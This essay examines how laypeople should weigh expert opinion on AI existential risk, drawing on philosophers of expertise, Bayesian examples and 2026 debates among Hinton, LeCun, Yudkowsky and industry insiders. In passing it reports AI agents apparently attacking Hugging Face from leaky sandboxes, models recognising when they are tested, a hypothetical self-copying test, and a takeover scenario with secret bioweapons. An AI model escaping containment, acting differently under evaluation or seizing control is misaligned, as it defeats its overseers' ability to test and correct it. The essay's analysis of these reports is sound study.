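This reply seems to give the churchgoer no answer to her pastor if she accepts that morality is his field. But she could ask what reason she ever had to think he was more reliable about it than she is.

An estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI probably fails all three conditions. It depends partly on what governments and companies will do, which is outside an engineer's field, and a civil servant may know things about governments that the engineer doesn't. The concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study also ended with very different estimates after reading much the same material, which suggests that more than one answer may be reasonable. So even a layperson who accepts Grundmann's argument needn't replace her own reasons with one expert's estimate.

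All three conditions could hold for a narrower question, such as whether a model tried to copy itself during a test. A layperson who hasn't seen the test records has nothing to add to the verdict of the engineers who have. On Lackey's view, she should weigh their verdict against her other evidence, but she has hardly any, so she would still end up believing what the engineers believe.

### Choosing between rival experts

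Before deferring to anyone, a layperson has to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two specialists who contradict each other. He can't rely on his own opinions about the subject, because if he trusted those he wouldn't need the specialists. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use instead:

- the arguments that the two experts give
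- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the two by third parties, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A layperson can't check many of the statements experts make in a debate, but can see whether they answer each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the layperson can't tell whether the answers are correct. Quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign of knowledge, because practice and coaching can produce them too.

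Arguments about AI danger are easier for outsiders to follow than most technical disputes. Anyone can see why an AI system that runs a warehouse would have a reason to avoid being unplugged, but it takes a specialist to judge whether today's training methods produce systems that act on such reasons. A layperson can therefore notice when an expert skips a step in the part she can follow. She shouldn't expect this to settle the disagreement, since the two sides in the eight-week study understood each other's arguments and still disagreed.

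A layperson can be justified in choosing a side when almost all the other experts agree with it, but Goldman thinks a small majority is weak evidence. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would still trust the scientists, because they depend less on a few opinion leaders. Experts are too divided on AI catastrophe for a layperson to settle much by counting how many are on each side.

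Credentials show that a person has mastered what her examiners consider basic to the field. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that she understands how models learn, but hardly any evidence that she can predict human extinction, because no examiner has been able to test that.

Interests are often the easiest of the five for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to fund research on the more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't measure bias exactly. But a reader who knows about the gap should give less weight to a company-funded report that finds nothing wrong.

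People on both sides of the AI debate have something to gain, so self-interest is seldom a reason to suspect only one side. Goldman also warns that a whole field may exaggerate its findings to attract money. Predictions that AI will cure every disease and warnings that it will kill everyone both make AI research seem important. A layperson should therefore be a little wary when researchers who otherwise disagree all say that their technology will soon be immensely powerful.

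Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. In 2001 only an astronomer could have said whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. In this way, a novice who has learned no astronomy can confirm that astronomers know what they are doing. Once he has confirmed that a few people are experts, he has some reason to trust those they have trained or recommend.

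Anyone can check forecasts of next year's AI test scores in the same way, but not forecasts of extinction. A layperson also can't use forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions to decide whose extinction forecast to believe, because in the institute's persuasion tournament there was almost no link between that accuracy and opinions about the long-term danger.

Together, the five kinds of evidence are more useful for rejecting a bad source than for picking the right one. A layperson can discount a speaker who ignores objections, has no relevant training and profits from being believed. She will still be left with several capable, apparently honest people who disagree.

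### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

A driver who knows nothing about engines can still judge a mechanic by whether the car starts. Some fields have no such test. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if recognising its experts takes expertise in the field. Morality and art may be examples, since a person with poor taste has trouble telling which critics have good taste.

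Nguyen doesn't think such people are helpless, but he warns that they can fall into what he calls a runaway echo chamber. A person with slightly bad judgement picks a slightly bad adviser. The adviser's lessons make her judgement worse, so she picks a worse adviser next time, and she feels at every step that she is learning.

Outsiders can check claims about what AI can do now by watching a system succeed or fail. Claims about the chance of extinction are much harder for them to check. A worried reader may find the gloomiest researchers the most sensible, learn from them which arguments are serious, and use that lesson to choose what to read next. A reader who thinks the whole thing is hype can do the same with skeptical researchers. Neither will meet a fact that obviously refutes them, as a driver does when the car won't start.

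Laypeople can partly protect themselves by judging advisers on claims that can be checked. A writer who keeps misreporting test results or laws is probably also careless about things readers can't look up. This method won't identify careful advisers who are wrong about the future.

### When agreement adds evidence

Goldman illustrates the trouble with counting experts by imagining a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more about the subject by asking a thousand of his followers, even though each follower is as reliable as the guru.

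Bayes' theorem shows why. A reader starts with a credence of 5% that an AI system is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 19. An expert who would warn against 60% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones warns against this one, which multiplies the odds by 3 to give 3 to 19, or 14%. Then a second expert gives the same warning. The reader should multiply the odds again, this time by the following ratio:

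chance that the second expert agrees with the first if the system is dangerous ÷ chance that she agrees if it is safe

Both chances assume that the first expert has already warned.

| Second expert | Agrees if dangerous | Agrees if safe | Ratio | Final odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates independently | 60% | 20% | 3 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| Always repeats the first expert | 100% | 100% | 1 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
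| Repeats the first expert 40% of the time, whatever the facts | 40% | 40% | 1 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Checks the first expert's reasoning and catches some errors | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 4.5 to 19 | 19% |

The expert who repeats her colleague's warning only 40% of the time is no more likely to agree with him when he is right than when he is wrong. Her agreement therefore gives a layperson no further reason to believe the warning, even though she may look fairly independent.

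A second expert who checks the first expert's reasoning does add evidence, even though she got the idea from him. Goldman describes such an expert, who listens to a colleague's reasons, thinks of objections he never considered, and accepts his conclusion only after finding that those objections fail. Her agreement is evidence because she could have disagreed. If she had, the ratio would have been 10/40, and the odds would have fallen to 0.75 to 19, or about 4%, which is lower than before either expert spoke.

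In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that agreement can have some value as evidence even when people don't form their views independently. For example, the way followers choose whom to follow might add evidence. If good judges of character and skill tend to gather around one researcher, the size of her following is some sign that she is reliable, even if none of them ever checks her claims. This helps laypeople only if they have reason to think the followers chose her for her character and skill, rather than because she was famous or had jobs to offer.

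John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson who doesn't know how experts reached their opinions could treat those opinions as independent until she learned otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third person. His caution seems right for AI. Many of the persuasion tournament's experts had links to effective altruism, so they may have met the same arguments in the same places. The superforecasters may also have shared habits, such as starting their forecasts from how rarely disasters happen.

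Experts in a group can keep some independence, but the number who agree doesn't show how much. An open letter with 500 signatures is weak evidence if most of the signers trusted the person who wrote it, and much stronger evidence if many of them had run their own tests or would have refused to sign a letter they thought mistaken.

### An apparent consensus among language models

Chatbots' estimates of existential risk from AI cluster near 10%, which may make them look like a large panel of experts in agreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* put AI Impacts' question for researchers, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times that of the models' answers. When asked for the most likely main cause of such a catastrophe, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of their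 answers.

Treating the models' answers as independent evidence would lead to absurd confidence. Suppose each model was only 1.1 times as likely to give an answer near 10% if that figure was about right as if it was badly wrong. Together, 241 such answers would multiply the odds that the figure was about right by more than nine billion.

The models' explanations suggest that much of the agreement comes from surveys, experts, forecasters and similar sources. Such sources appear in 18% of the explanations and may have influenced others that don't cite them. If the models are repeating published estimates, their answers would have been much the same whether or not those estimates were any good, just as a guru's followers repeat what he says whether or not he is right.

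Two of the study's results may reflect more than repetition. Models that cost more to use, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's answer rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million tokens (small pieces of text) to 13.2% at $16. Newer models' estimates were also closer to one another than older models' were. Perhaps the better models are starting to draw on some information about their own abilities. But price is a rough guide to ability, and the newer models' estimates may be closer because those models share more training data.

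The study suggests testing this by withholding published estimates from a model's training and checking whether its answer changes. If the answer were still about 10%, that would be some evidence that the model hadn't copied the figure, though it could have learned the same arguments that persuaded the experts.

### Experts who think for themselves

Experts face a conflict between forming the most accurate beliefs they can and being useful to outsiders. An engineer who learns that a respected colleague disagrees with her has a reason to change her mind. But if all engineers adjust their views this way, their opinions converge, and a layperson who counts each opinion as independent will overestimate how much evidence there is.

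Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, distinguishes what an expert believes from what she accepts when she speaks as an expert. A patient who asks for a second opinion wants the second doctor to set the first doctor's diagnosis aside and judge from the symptoms and test results. The second doctor may privately give her colleague's view some weight, but she is more useful to the patient if she reports what she would have concluded without it.

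Dellsén argues that, other things being equal, agreement among experts is a more reliable guide to the truth when they judge for themselves. An expert can judge for herself and still be persuaded by a colleague's argument, as long as she doesn't adopt his conclusion just because he holds it. Independence is a matter of degree, and Dellsén thinks even a little is worth having.

Dellsén adds in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves* that the benefit of thinking for oneself goes mainly to the group. Someone else is usually at least as well placed to answer a question, so a person who cares only about being right herself could often ask them. By working it out separately, she gives everyone else a better check on the answer.

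Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask what they believe, so the answers can include opinions they have heard from one another. A survey could instead ask each researcher for two estimates, one based on the evidence she has examined herself and one that takes her colleagues' opinions into account. If the first estimates clustered around 10%, that would be much stronger evidence than if the second ones did.

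The same reasoning applies to the Delphi study of AI risks. Agreement in its first round would be better evidence than agreement in its last, unless participants changed their answers because of arguments they had judged for themselves. The final answers may still be more accurate, but they amount to fewer separate opinions than there were participants.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally well informed and equally good at judging it. Adam Elga gives a simpler version, in which you should regard someone as your peer if you think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken.

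Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a €242 restaurant bill by five in their heads. One gets about €48 and the other gets €45. Elga and David Christensen hold that each should give the other's answer as much weight as her own, so both should become less confident and move closer to the other's answer. Thomas Kelly objects that the evidence still matters. The right answer is €48.40, so the friend who calculated correctly has better grounds for her answer, and the friend who made the mistake should revise hers more.

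Both views have trouble with some cases. In an extreme version of the restaurant example, which Grundmann takes from Christensen, one friend says that each person owes €450, which is more than the whole bill. It would be silly for the other friend to move halfway toward that figure. In *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement*, Grundmann rejects both views and argues for a version of preemption here as well.

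Two safety researchers might study the same test results and put the chance of a serious accident at 20% and 2%. If they are peers, Elga and Christensen would say both should move to around 11%. Kelly would say how far each should move depends on what the results support. If they support 2%, the researcher who said 2% should move only a little, and her colleague should move much closer to 2%.

A layperson isn't a peer of either researcher and can't tell who read the results correctly. If she thinks each is equally likely to have done so and averages their estimates, she gets 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2%, or 11%, whichever philosopher is right. (Other ways of combining the estimates give different answers.) So the two views differ more on what the researchers should do than on where she should start. Under either view, she can lean towards one researcher if she finds independent evidence in that researcher's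 favour, such as a better track record on similar tests.

The views differ on how a layperson should judge experts who don't change their minds. The concerned and sceptical groups in the eight-week study ended with estimates of 20% and 0.12%. If they were peers and knew it, Elga and Christensen would have to call both groups stubborn, while Kelly could say that one of them was right to keep its estimate.

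The participants may not have regarded each other as peers, though. They also disagreed about how quickly the world changes and how far to trust long arguments, and a participant who thought the other group was wrong about both had reason to doubt that its members were as reliable about AI as he was. This doesn't help an outsider choose between the groups, because each had the same reason to doubt the other.

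The outsider can learn from what both groups agree on. Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and how it bears on the primary ones. Lackey gives the example of abortion, where people who disagree completely about whether it is wrong mostly agree on which issues are relevant. In the eight-week study, even the sceptics said they would take real demonstrations of dangerous abilities seriously. A layperson who can't decide between 20% and 0.12% can still learn from both groups which test results to watch for, and can be suspicious of anyone who insists, after such a result, that it is irrelevant.

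## What fame and inside access add to a warning

The attack on Hugging Face was roughly the kind of result that both sides had said they would take seriously, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, drew opposite lessons from it. Hinton compared it to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and predicted an AI "Chernobyl" in 2026 or 2027, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, a Romanian report on an interview with the Guardian. According to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), LeCun said he had "zero concerns", blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test AI, and called such incidents "totally preventable".

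Prominence, technical achievement and access to unpublished facts are different kinds of authority, though people often treat them as one. Hinton is famous and has done very important work, but he left Google in 2023 and no longer sees a company's unreleased systems as an employee. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, did see such systems, though hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of him until his resignation post drew more than 115 million views.

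Prominent speakers get a hearing. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026) reports that on 13 November Hinton took part in a session on AI when the European Union's leaders met in Dublin. Earlier that week in Toronto he had heard a lecture by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), Christiano said that if laboratories built as fast as they could, the odds of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip. Hinton called the warning terrifying and said he would pass it on to government leaders that Friday.

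A prime minister who already knew Christiano's estimate would learn little from hearing Hinton repeat it, unless Hinton had checked the reasoning himself. People repeating the estimate could also leave out its conditions. In September Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. His coin-flip estimate assumed that nobody intervened, so the two figures may be compatible, but someone who hears only "coin flip" will think he has become far more pessimistic.

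### What a prize is evidence of

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. The award is good evidence that all three understand how such networks learn. But a layperson can't use it to choose between their views on extinction, because all three have it. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but that too was for work on neural networks, so it mostly confirms the same achievement.

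Counting famous names doesn't help much either. Among the three laureates, LeCun is outnumbered two to one. But VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* describes a public argument in 2023 in which Andrew Ng, co-founder of the research group Google Brain, sided with LeCun, making it two against two. Hinton and LeCun disagreed about how dangerous neural networks would be even though they had agreed about what the networks would achieve. A year earlier, both had rejected critics' claims that deep learning had "hit a wall".

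LeCun's calm depends partly on his forecast about superhuman AI. He has said that some technology leaders wrongly believe it is just around the corner and will resemble current language models. Even if his explanation of the Hugging Face attack is correct, people could still have reason to worry. He told Forlini that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity, and a company that builds an insecure sandbox for today's agents may build another for much more capable ones.

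### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton's best-known failed prediction was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said people should stop training them because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers Hinton's extraordinary confidence. Bengio was also on stage, and nobody objected.

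Ten years after Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists and still doesn't have enough. Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). Hinton has since told the New York Times that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

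Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes perform procedures, so a program that helps them read scans faster gives them more time for this other work. AI has helped make scans cheaper and faster, which increases demand for them. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Hinton's research on neural networks gave him no special knowledge of radiologists' other duties, the demand for scans or insurance rules.

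Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. A radiologist's residency often lasts five or six years, so a doctor who began one in 2016 would have finished at about the time Hinton first expected AI to overtake her. She would have wasted several years if he was right, but if he was wrong and hospitals had followed his advice, patients would now face a much worse shortage of radiologists. Choosing between those risks takes knowledge of hospitals as well as of AI. A doctor writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

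The Decoder advises AI researchers to avoid sweeping predictions about professions they may not fully understand. The same caution applies to predictions about governments, so Hinton's mistake about radiology weakens his claims about how long politicians have to act more than it weakens his account of how an AI system might escape control. It was also a single forecast, and people remember it because it failed so badly. Huang told the podcaster Ezra Klein that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, but Hinton spent decades working on neural networks before they became useful, and his confidence in them turned out to be justified.

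### Whether to defer to Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky has influence because he helped to develop the arguments about AI risk and has probably thought about them for longer than anyone else. By 2022 he was saying publicly that AI with the wrong goals was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should give his estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel's evidence included three earlier forecasts:

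| Date | Yudkowsky's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology by 2010, leading to human extinction by default | Neither happened |
| 2001 | His small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It didn't |
| 2008 | A few programmers with little computing power would probably build an AI that soon transformed the world | Not settled, but progress so far has needed huge amounts of computing power and data |

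Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first forecast. Garfinkel admitted that he had picked bad predictions on purpose and that a full review would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson, also made mistakes, including praising an AI project that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits, which he called extremely high.

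An AI safety researcher replied under the post that people who explore a new subject should be expected to have mixed records. People with clean records have often made no big claims, so judging everyone by their failures rewards those who say little. The researcher thought deference was most useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had done better on that than almost anyone. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are separate abilities.

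Another commenter showed why someone deciding whether to spend money on pandemics or AI should distinguish a 99.99% chance that AI kills everyone from a 50% chance. At 99.99%, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity makes a lasting difference in only one future out of 10,000. At 50%, it does so in half of them.

The researcher who defended Yudkowsky suggested correcting for his overconfidence rather than ignoring him. Suppose Yudkowsky gives a claim a 90% chance of being true and everyone else gives it 10%. A reader who thinks he is twice as confident as he should be could halve his estimate to 45%, then give that 30% of the weight and the others' estimate 70%. The result is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%, about double the others' estimate and far below his. This result depends on the 30% weight, which is a guess.

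A layperson has good reason to follow the researcher's advice and read Yudkowsky, but should be more cautious about relying on him for a probability, as Garfinkel recommends. Garfinkel later conceded that he had done too little to weigh the old failures against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject. Yudkowsky has often warned against too much deference and asks people to judge his arguments.

### What insiders can know first

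An insider is someone who works, or recently worked, at a company developing the most capable AI systems. Insiders can learn about a model's abilities before its release. Shapira's *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027* links to 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released from a model the public couldn't use. Before OpenAI published them, employees could see the model's work, but outsiders had little way to judge its mathematics.

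Insiders can also hear about failures first. In another 2026 case, OpenAI waited before telling Australia about access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. During the delay, an employee who knew what had happened could have given a more useful warning than any outside professor. But companies don't always know first. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

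People inside a company may also know about disagreements that it doesn't discuss in public, but they may not feel free to reveal them. In 2023 Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, complained that Hinton hadn't spoken out during his decade at the company, especially after it ousted Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of language models. ABC News' *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions* reports that Hinton said he had only recently changed his mind about how well AI could reason. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an employee is silent because she sees no danger or because she doesn't want to lose her job.

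Coxon's statements show that inside access can be much more valuable for some claims than for others. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to his three years at "the lab", but those years covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

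| Coxon's claim | What his access adds |
|---|---|
| AI models know when people are testing them | A lot, because he says he saw it every day at work, and other researchers can check |
| Executives are more frightened in private than they admit to the press | Something, because he heard them, but outsiders can't check private conversations |
| He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors | A little, because one employee sees only part of a company in four months |
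| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Very little, because the claim is about systems that don't exist yet |

Coxon accepts that the danger lies in the future. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him telling CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He fears systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, and he doubts that the industry is on track to stop a global race. That doubt is partly a prediction about how politicians will behave, which a company's test records can't show.

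He told WIRED that his colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". As an employee, he was well placed to report what they thought. But people who work together hear the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence of danger than agreement among people who had never met.

### What it costs to warn

A warning is stronger evidence when the speaker would have been unlikely to give it if there were no danger. Suppose a reader has a credence of 10% that a company's next system will be seriously dangerous. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the method:

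| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Ratio | Credence after a warning | Credence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 13% | 5% |
| Employee who must give up shares to warn | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 40% | 8% |

The chief executive might want to look responsible or influence a new law, so he would probably give a warning whether or not the danger was real. His warning barely changes the reader's mind, and she would learn more from his silence. The employee has much to lose by speaking, so she would probably keep quiet either way. The reader therefore learns a lot if the employee does speak.

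Coxon looks more like the employee. He told Mills that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which he accused of irresponsibility in the same post. He also gained an enormous audience, which may help him in other ways. An outsider therefore can't calculate how much he lost overall by giving the warning, though none of this shows that he was insincere.

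Comparisons with earlier resignations are also uncertain. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* states that most other researchers who left over safety had cashed out their shares first. It credits the story to Axios, where Mills wrote only that they left after their shares had "presumably" vested, or become theirs to keep. Someone who keeps vested shares still loses money if her warning lowers their price.

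A reader also has to allow for how she heard of Coxon. If an AI company posed no danger and had 1,000 employees, each with a 0.5% chance of resigning this year with a public warning, the chance that at least one would do so is more than 99% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). Newspapers would report that resignation but not the employees who stayed. The ratio of 6 would apply to an employee the reader had picked beforehand, but not to whichever one made the news.

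### The colleagues who stayed

The number of people who stayed also matters. Suppose ten employees know the same facts, decide independently, and each behave like the employee in the table. If one leaves with a warning and nine remain silent, the combined ratio is 6 × (0.70 ÷ 0.95)⁹, or about 0.4. On these assumptions, the reader's credence falls from 10% to about 4%, so one resignation out of ten would be reassuring.

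The calculation assumes that people who stay silent are less likely to have seen a danger, which may be wrong at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI act as people intend), stayed and publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

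Coxon says people at Anthropic feel they must build the technology first, despite the risk, because they think no other company will act responsibly. Some colleagues may stay because they hope to make it safer from inside, and others because they are waiting for their shares or think Coxon is wrong. Only the last of these reasons is evidence against his warning. Outsiders would learn much more from an anonymous survey asking staff for their estimates of the risk and their reasons for staying than from the number of resignations.

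### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some people suspect AI companies of warning about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Coxon wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", but this is weak evidence, since someone running a marketing stunt would deny it too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* reports that he also said many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and admit to more fear in private. If that is true, it counts against the marketing claim, because advertisers have a reason to exaggerate in public.

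In 2023, Ng made a different accusation, that large technology companies were "lying" about some risks to bring in strict regulation and shut down competition. LeCun, who worked for Meta at the time, was less harsh and thought some of the leaders were genuinely worried but wrong. He still fears that dominant companies will shape the rules to suit themselves, and De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports that this worries him more than extinction. But he also told Forlini that saying AI can kill us all is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

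LeCun's two opinions are consistent, because a warning could frighten customers and still help a company influence lawmakers. An outsider could test Ng's claim by looking at the rules companies ask for. Rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow would fit his explanation. Requests for limits on those large companies would fit it less well, provided the companies kept asking once lawmakers seemed likely to agree.

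Commercial motives also can't explain every warning. Bengio, unlike the other two laureates, hadn't taken a job with a large technology company when he joined Hinton in warning about AI in 2023. Coxon gave up shares, and Hinton had left Google. They could all be mistaken, but none of them was selling a company's chatbot. The claim that warnings are marketing is more useful as a reason to be careful with executives' statements than as an explanation of why people who understand AI are afraid.

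### Reassurance from people who profit

The same test applies to people who say there is little to fear. Jensen Huang has a large commercial interest in AI because his company, Nvidia, sells chips used to train it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the head of a chipmaker would offer reassurance with probability 0.95 if AI were safe and 0.8 if it were dangerous, and would otherwise give a warning. His reassurance would lower a reader's credence in the danger from 10% to about 9%. A warning from him would be four times as likely if AI were dangerous (0.2 against 0.05), so it would raise her credence from 10% to about 31%.

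Huang's interest doesn't make his arguments wrong. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he called predictions of doom hurtful. According to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), he also objected to Hinton's estimate of a 10% or greater risk, saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He is right that a prize can't turn an estimate into a measurement. Hinton agrees that nobody can calculate the risk accurately. He told the Guardian that he uses the number to show that the danger is serious, and that people wouldn't board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. But if nobody can calculate the risk, Huang's estimate of virtually zero isn't scientific either.

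Huang also gives reasons that outsiders can check, whatever they think of his motives. Whiteside reports in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation* that Huang attributes the recent incidents to AI companies' move from experiments to products, where safety matters more. Huang also thinks existing laws are enough until somebody finds a gap in them. A lawyer could look for such a gap, and an engineer could see whether accidents become rarer as companies gain experience.

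LeCun has interests of his own. His new company, AMI Labs, works on "world models", a kind of AI for the physical world that he expects to overtake language models. He could benefit if investors lost confidence in his rivals' technology, and strict rules could make it harder for a small company to compete. But in 2023 he already thought fears of extinction were exaggerated, so the company can't be the original cause of his opinion.

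### What a signature shows

Open letters are supposed to carry more weight than individual opinions. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement. As quoted by International Business Times Australia, it called on the world to give the danger of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but LeCun didn't. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign as honestly as someone who put it at 50%, so the signatures don't show how likely anyone thought extinction was.

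In the June 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, wrote that AI companies had important information about their systems' risks and only weak obligations to share it. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed. As insiders, they were well placed to know what companies kept secret, and a reader could support their requests without accepting any estimate of the danger.

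By 2026 the debate had moved to how fast AI should be developed. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and on 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that countries cooperate. Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. He evidently accepts that some models should wait, but he seems to want each company to decide for itself.

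Hinton told the Guardian he believes Zuckerberg, Altman and Elon Musk understand the risks but would rather make money. Neither his prizes nor his years at Google give him knowledge of their motives. Zuckerberg might sincerely think it's enough for each company to decide on its own to delay a model. Readers can judge that idea by asking whether a company would still delay a model if its rivals didn't.

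A signature shows that a person was willing to support a statement in public, but not whether she examined the evidence herself. The number of signatures also means little unless organisers say how many people they asked, which they seldom do. A list of 2,000 names could come from 2,500 requests or from 50,000.

Promises that outsiders can check are more informative. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI then promised to do the same. Such evaluators can see unpublished facts without depending on a company for their careers, provided it gives them enough access and lets them publish bad news. METR's independent assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 suggests how they could give the public more than a company's word. In Shapira's summary, METR found that Anthropic's AI research was advancing about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible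 for roughly 80% of the improvement.

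## Weighing lay scepticism against expert opinion

An outside evaluator can tell the public how fast a company's research is advancing, but many people doubt that the research could end in disaster at all. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, where the audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why people who protest against data centres have so little to do with people who fear extinction.

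Few academics have examined the arguments of people who doubt that AI poses an existential risk. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that these critics mostly make their case in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces. A layperson could easily share four of their doubts: the danger sounds like science fiction, experts have predicted disasters that never came, the AI people use makes simple mistakes, and estimates of the risk are guesses.

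### The danger sounds like science fiction

Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calling the arguments for doom "sci-fi". Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry has taken advantage of a long history of stories about intelligent machines.

Rejecting a claim only because it resembles a film would be the genetic fallacy. A better objection is that detailed stories tend to seem more likely than they are. Wennerberg quotes a scenario from the AI 2027 website in which an AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Each detail makes the story more vivid but less probable. If it had five steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story would have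 only a 33% chance. Psychologists call overrating such combinations the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky (2008) discusses it in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, although he is now among the most alarmed people in the debate.

However, a story describes only one way things could go wrong. A burglar probably won't come through the bathroom window on a Tuesday with a crowbar, but that doesn't make the house safe. The sceptic can fairly reply that somebody should be able to describe at least one plausible scenario. According to Gulf News, Coxon admitted that he finds it very difficult to convey specific ones.

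Some academic writing on existential risk from AI deserves scepticism. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support. Several of the papers defined dangerous AI as conscious or sentient, and one held that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. But the review left out the books and blogs where much of the debate takes place, so it doesn't show that the best arguments are this weak.

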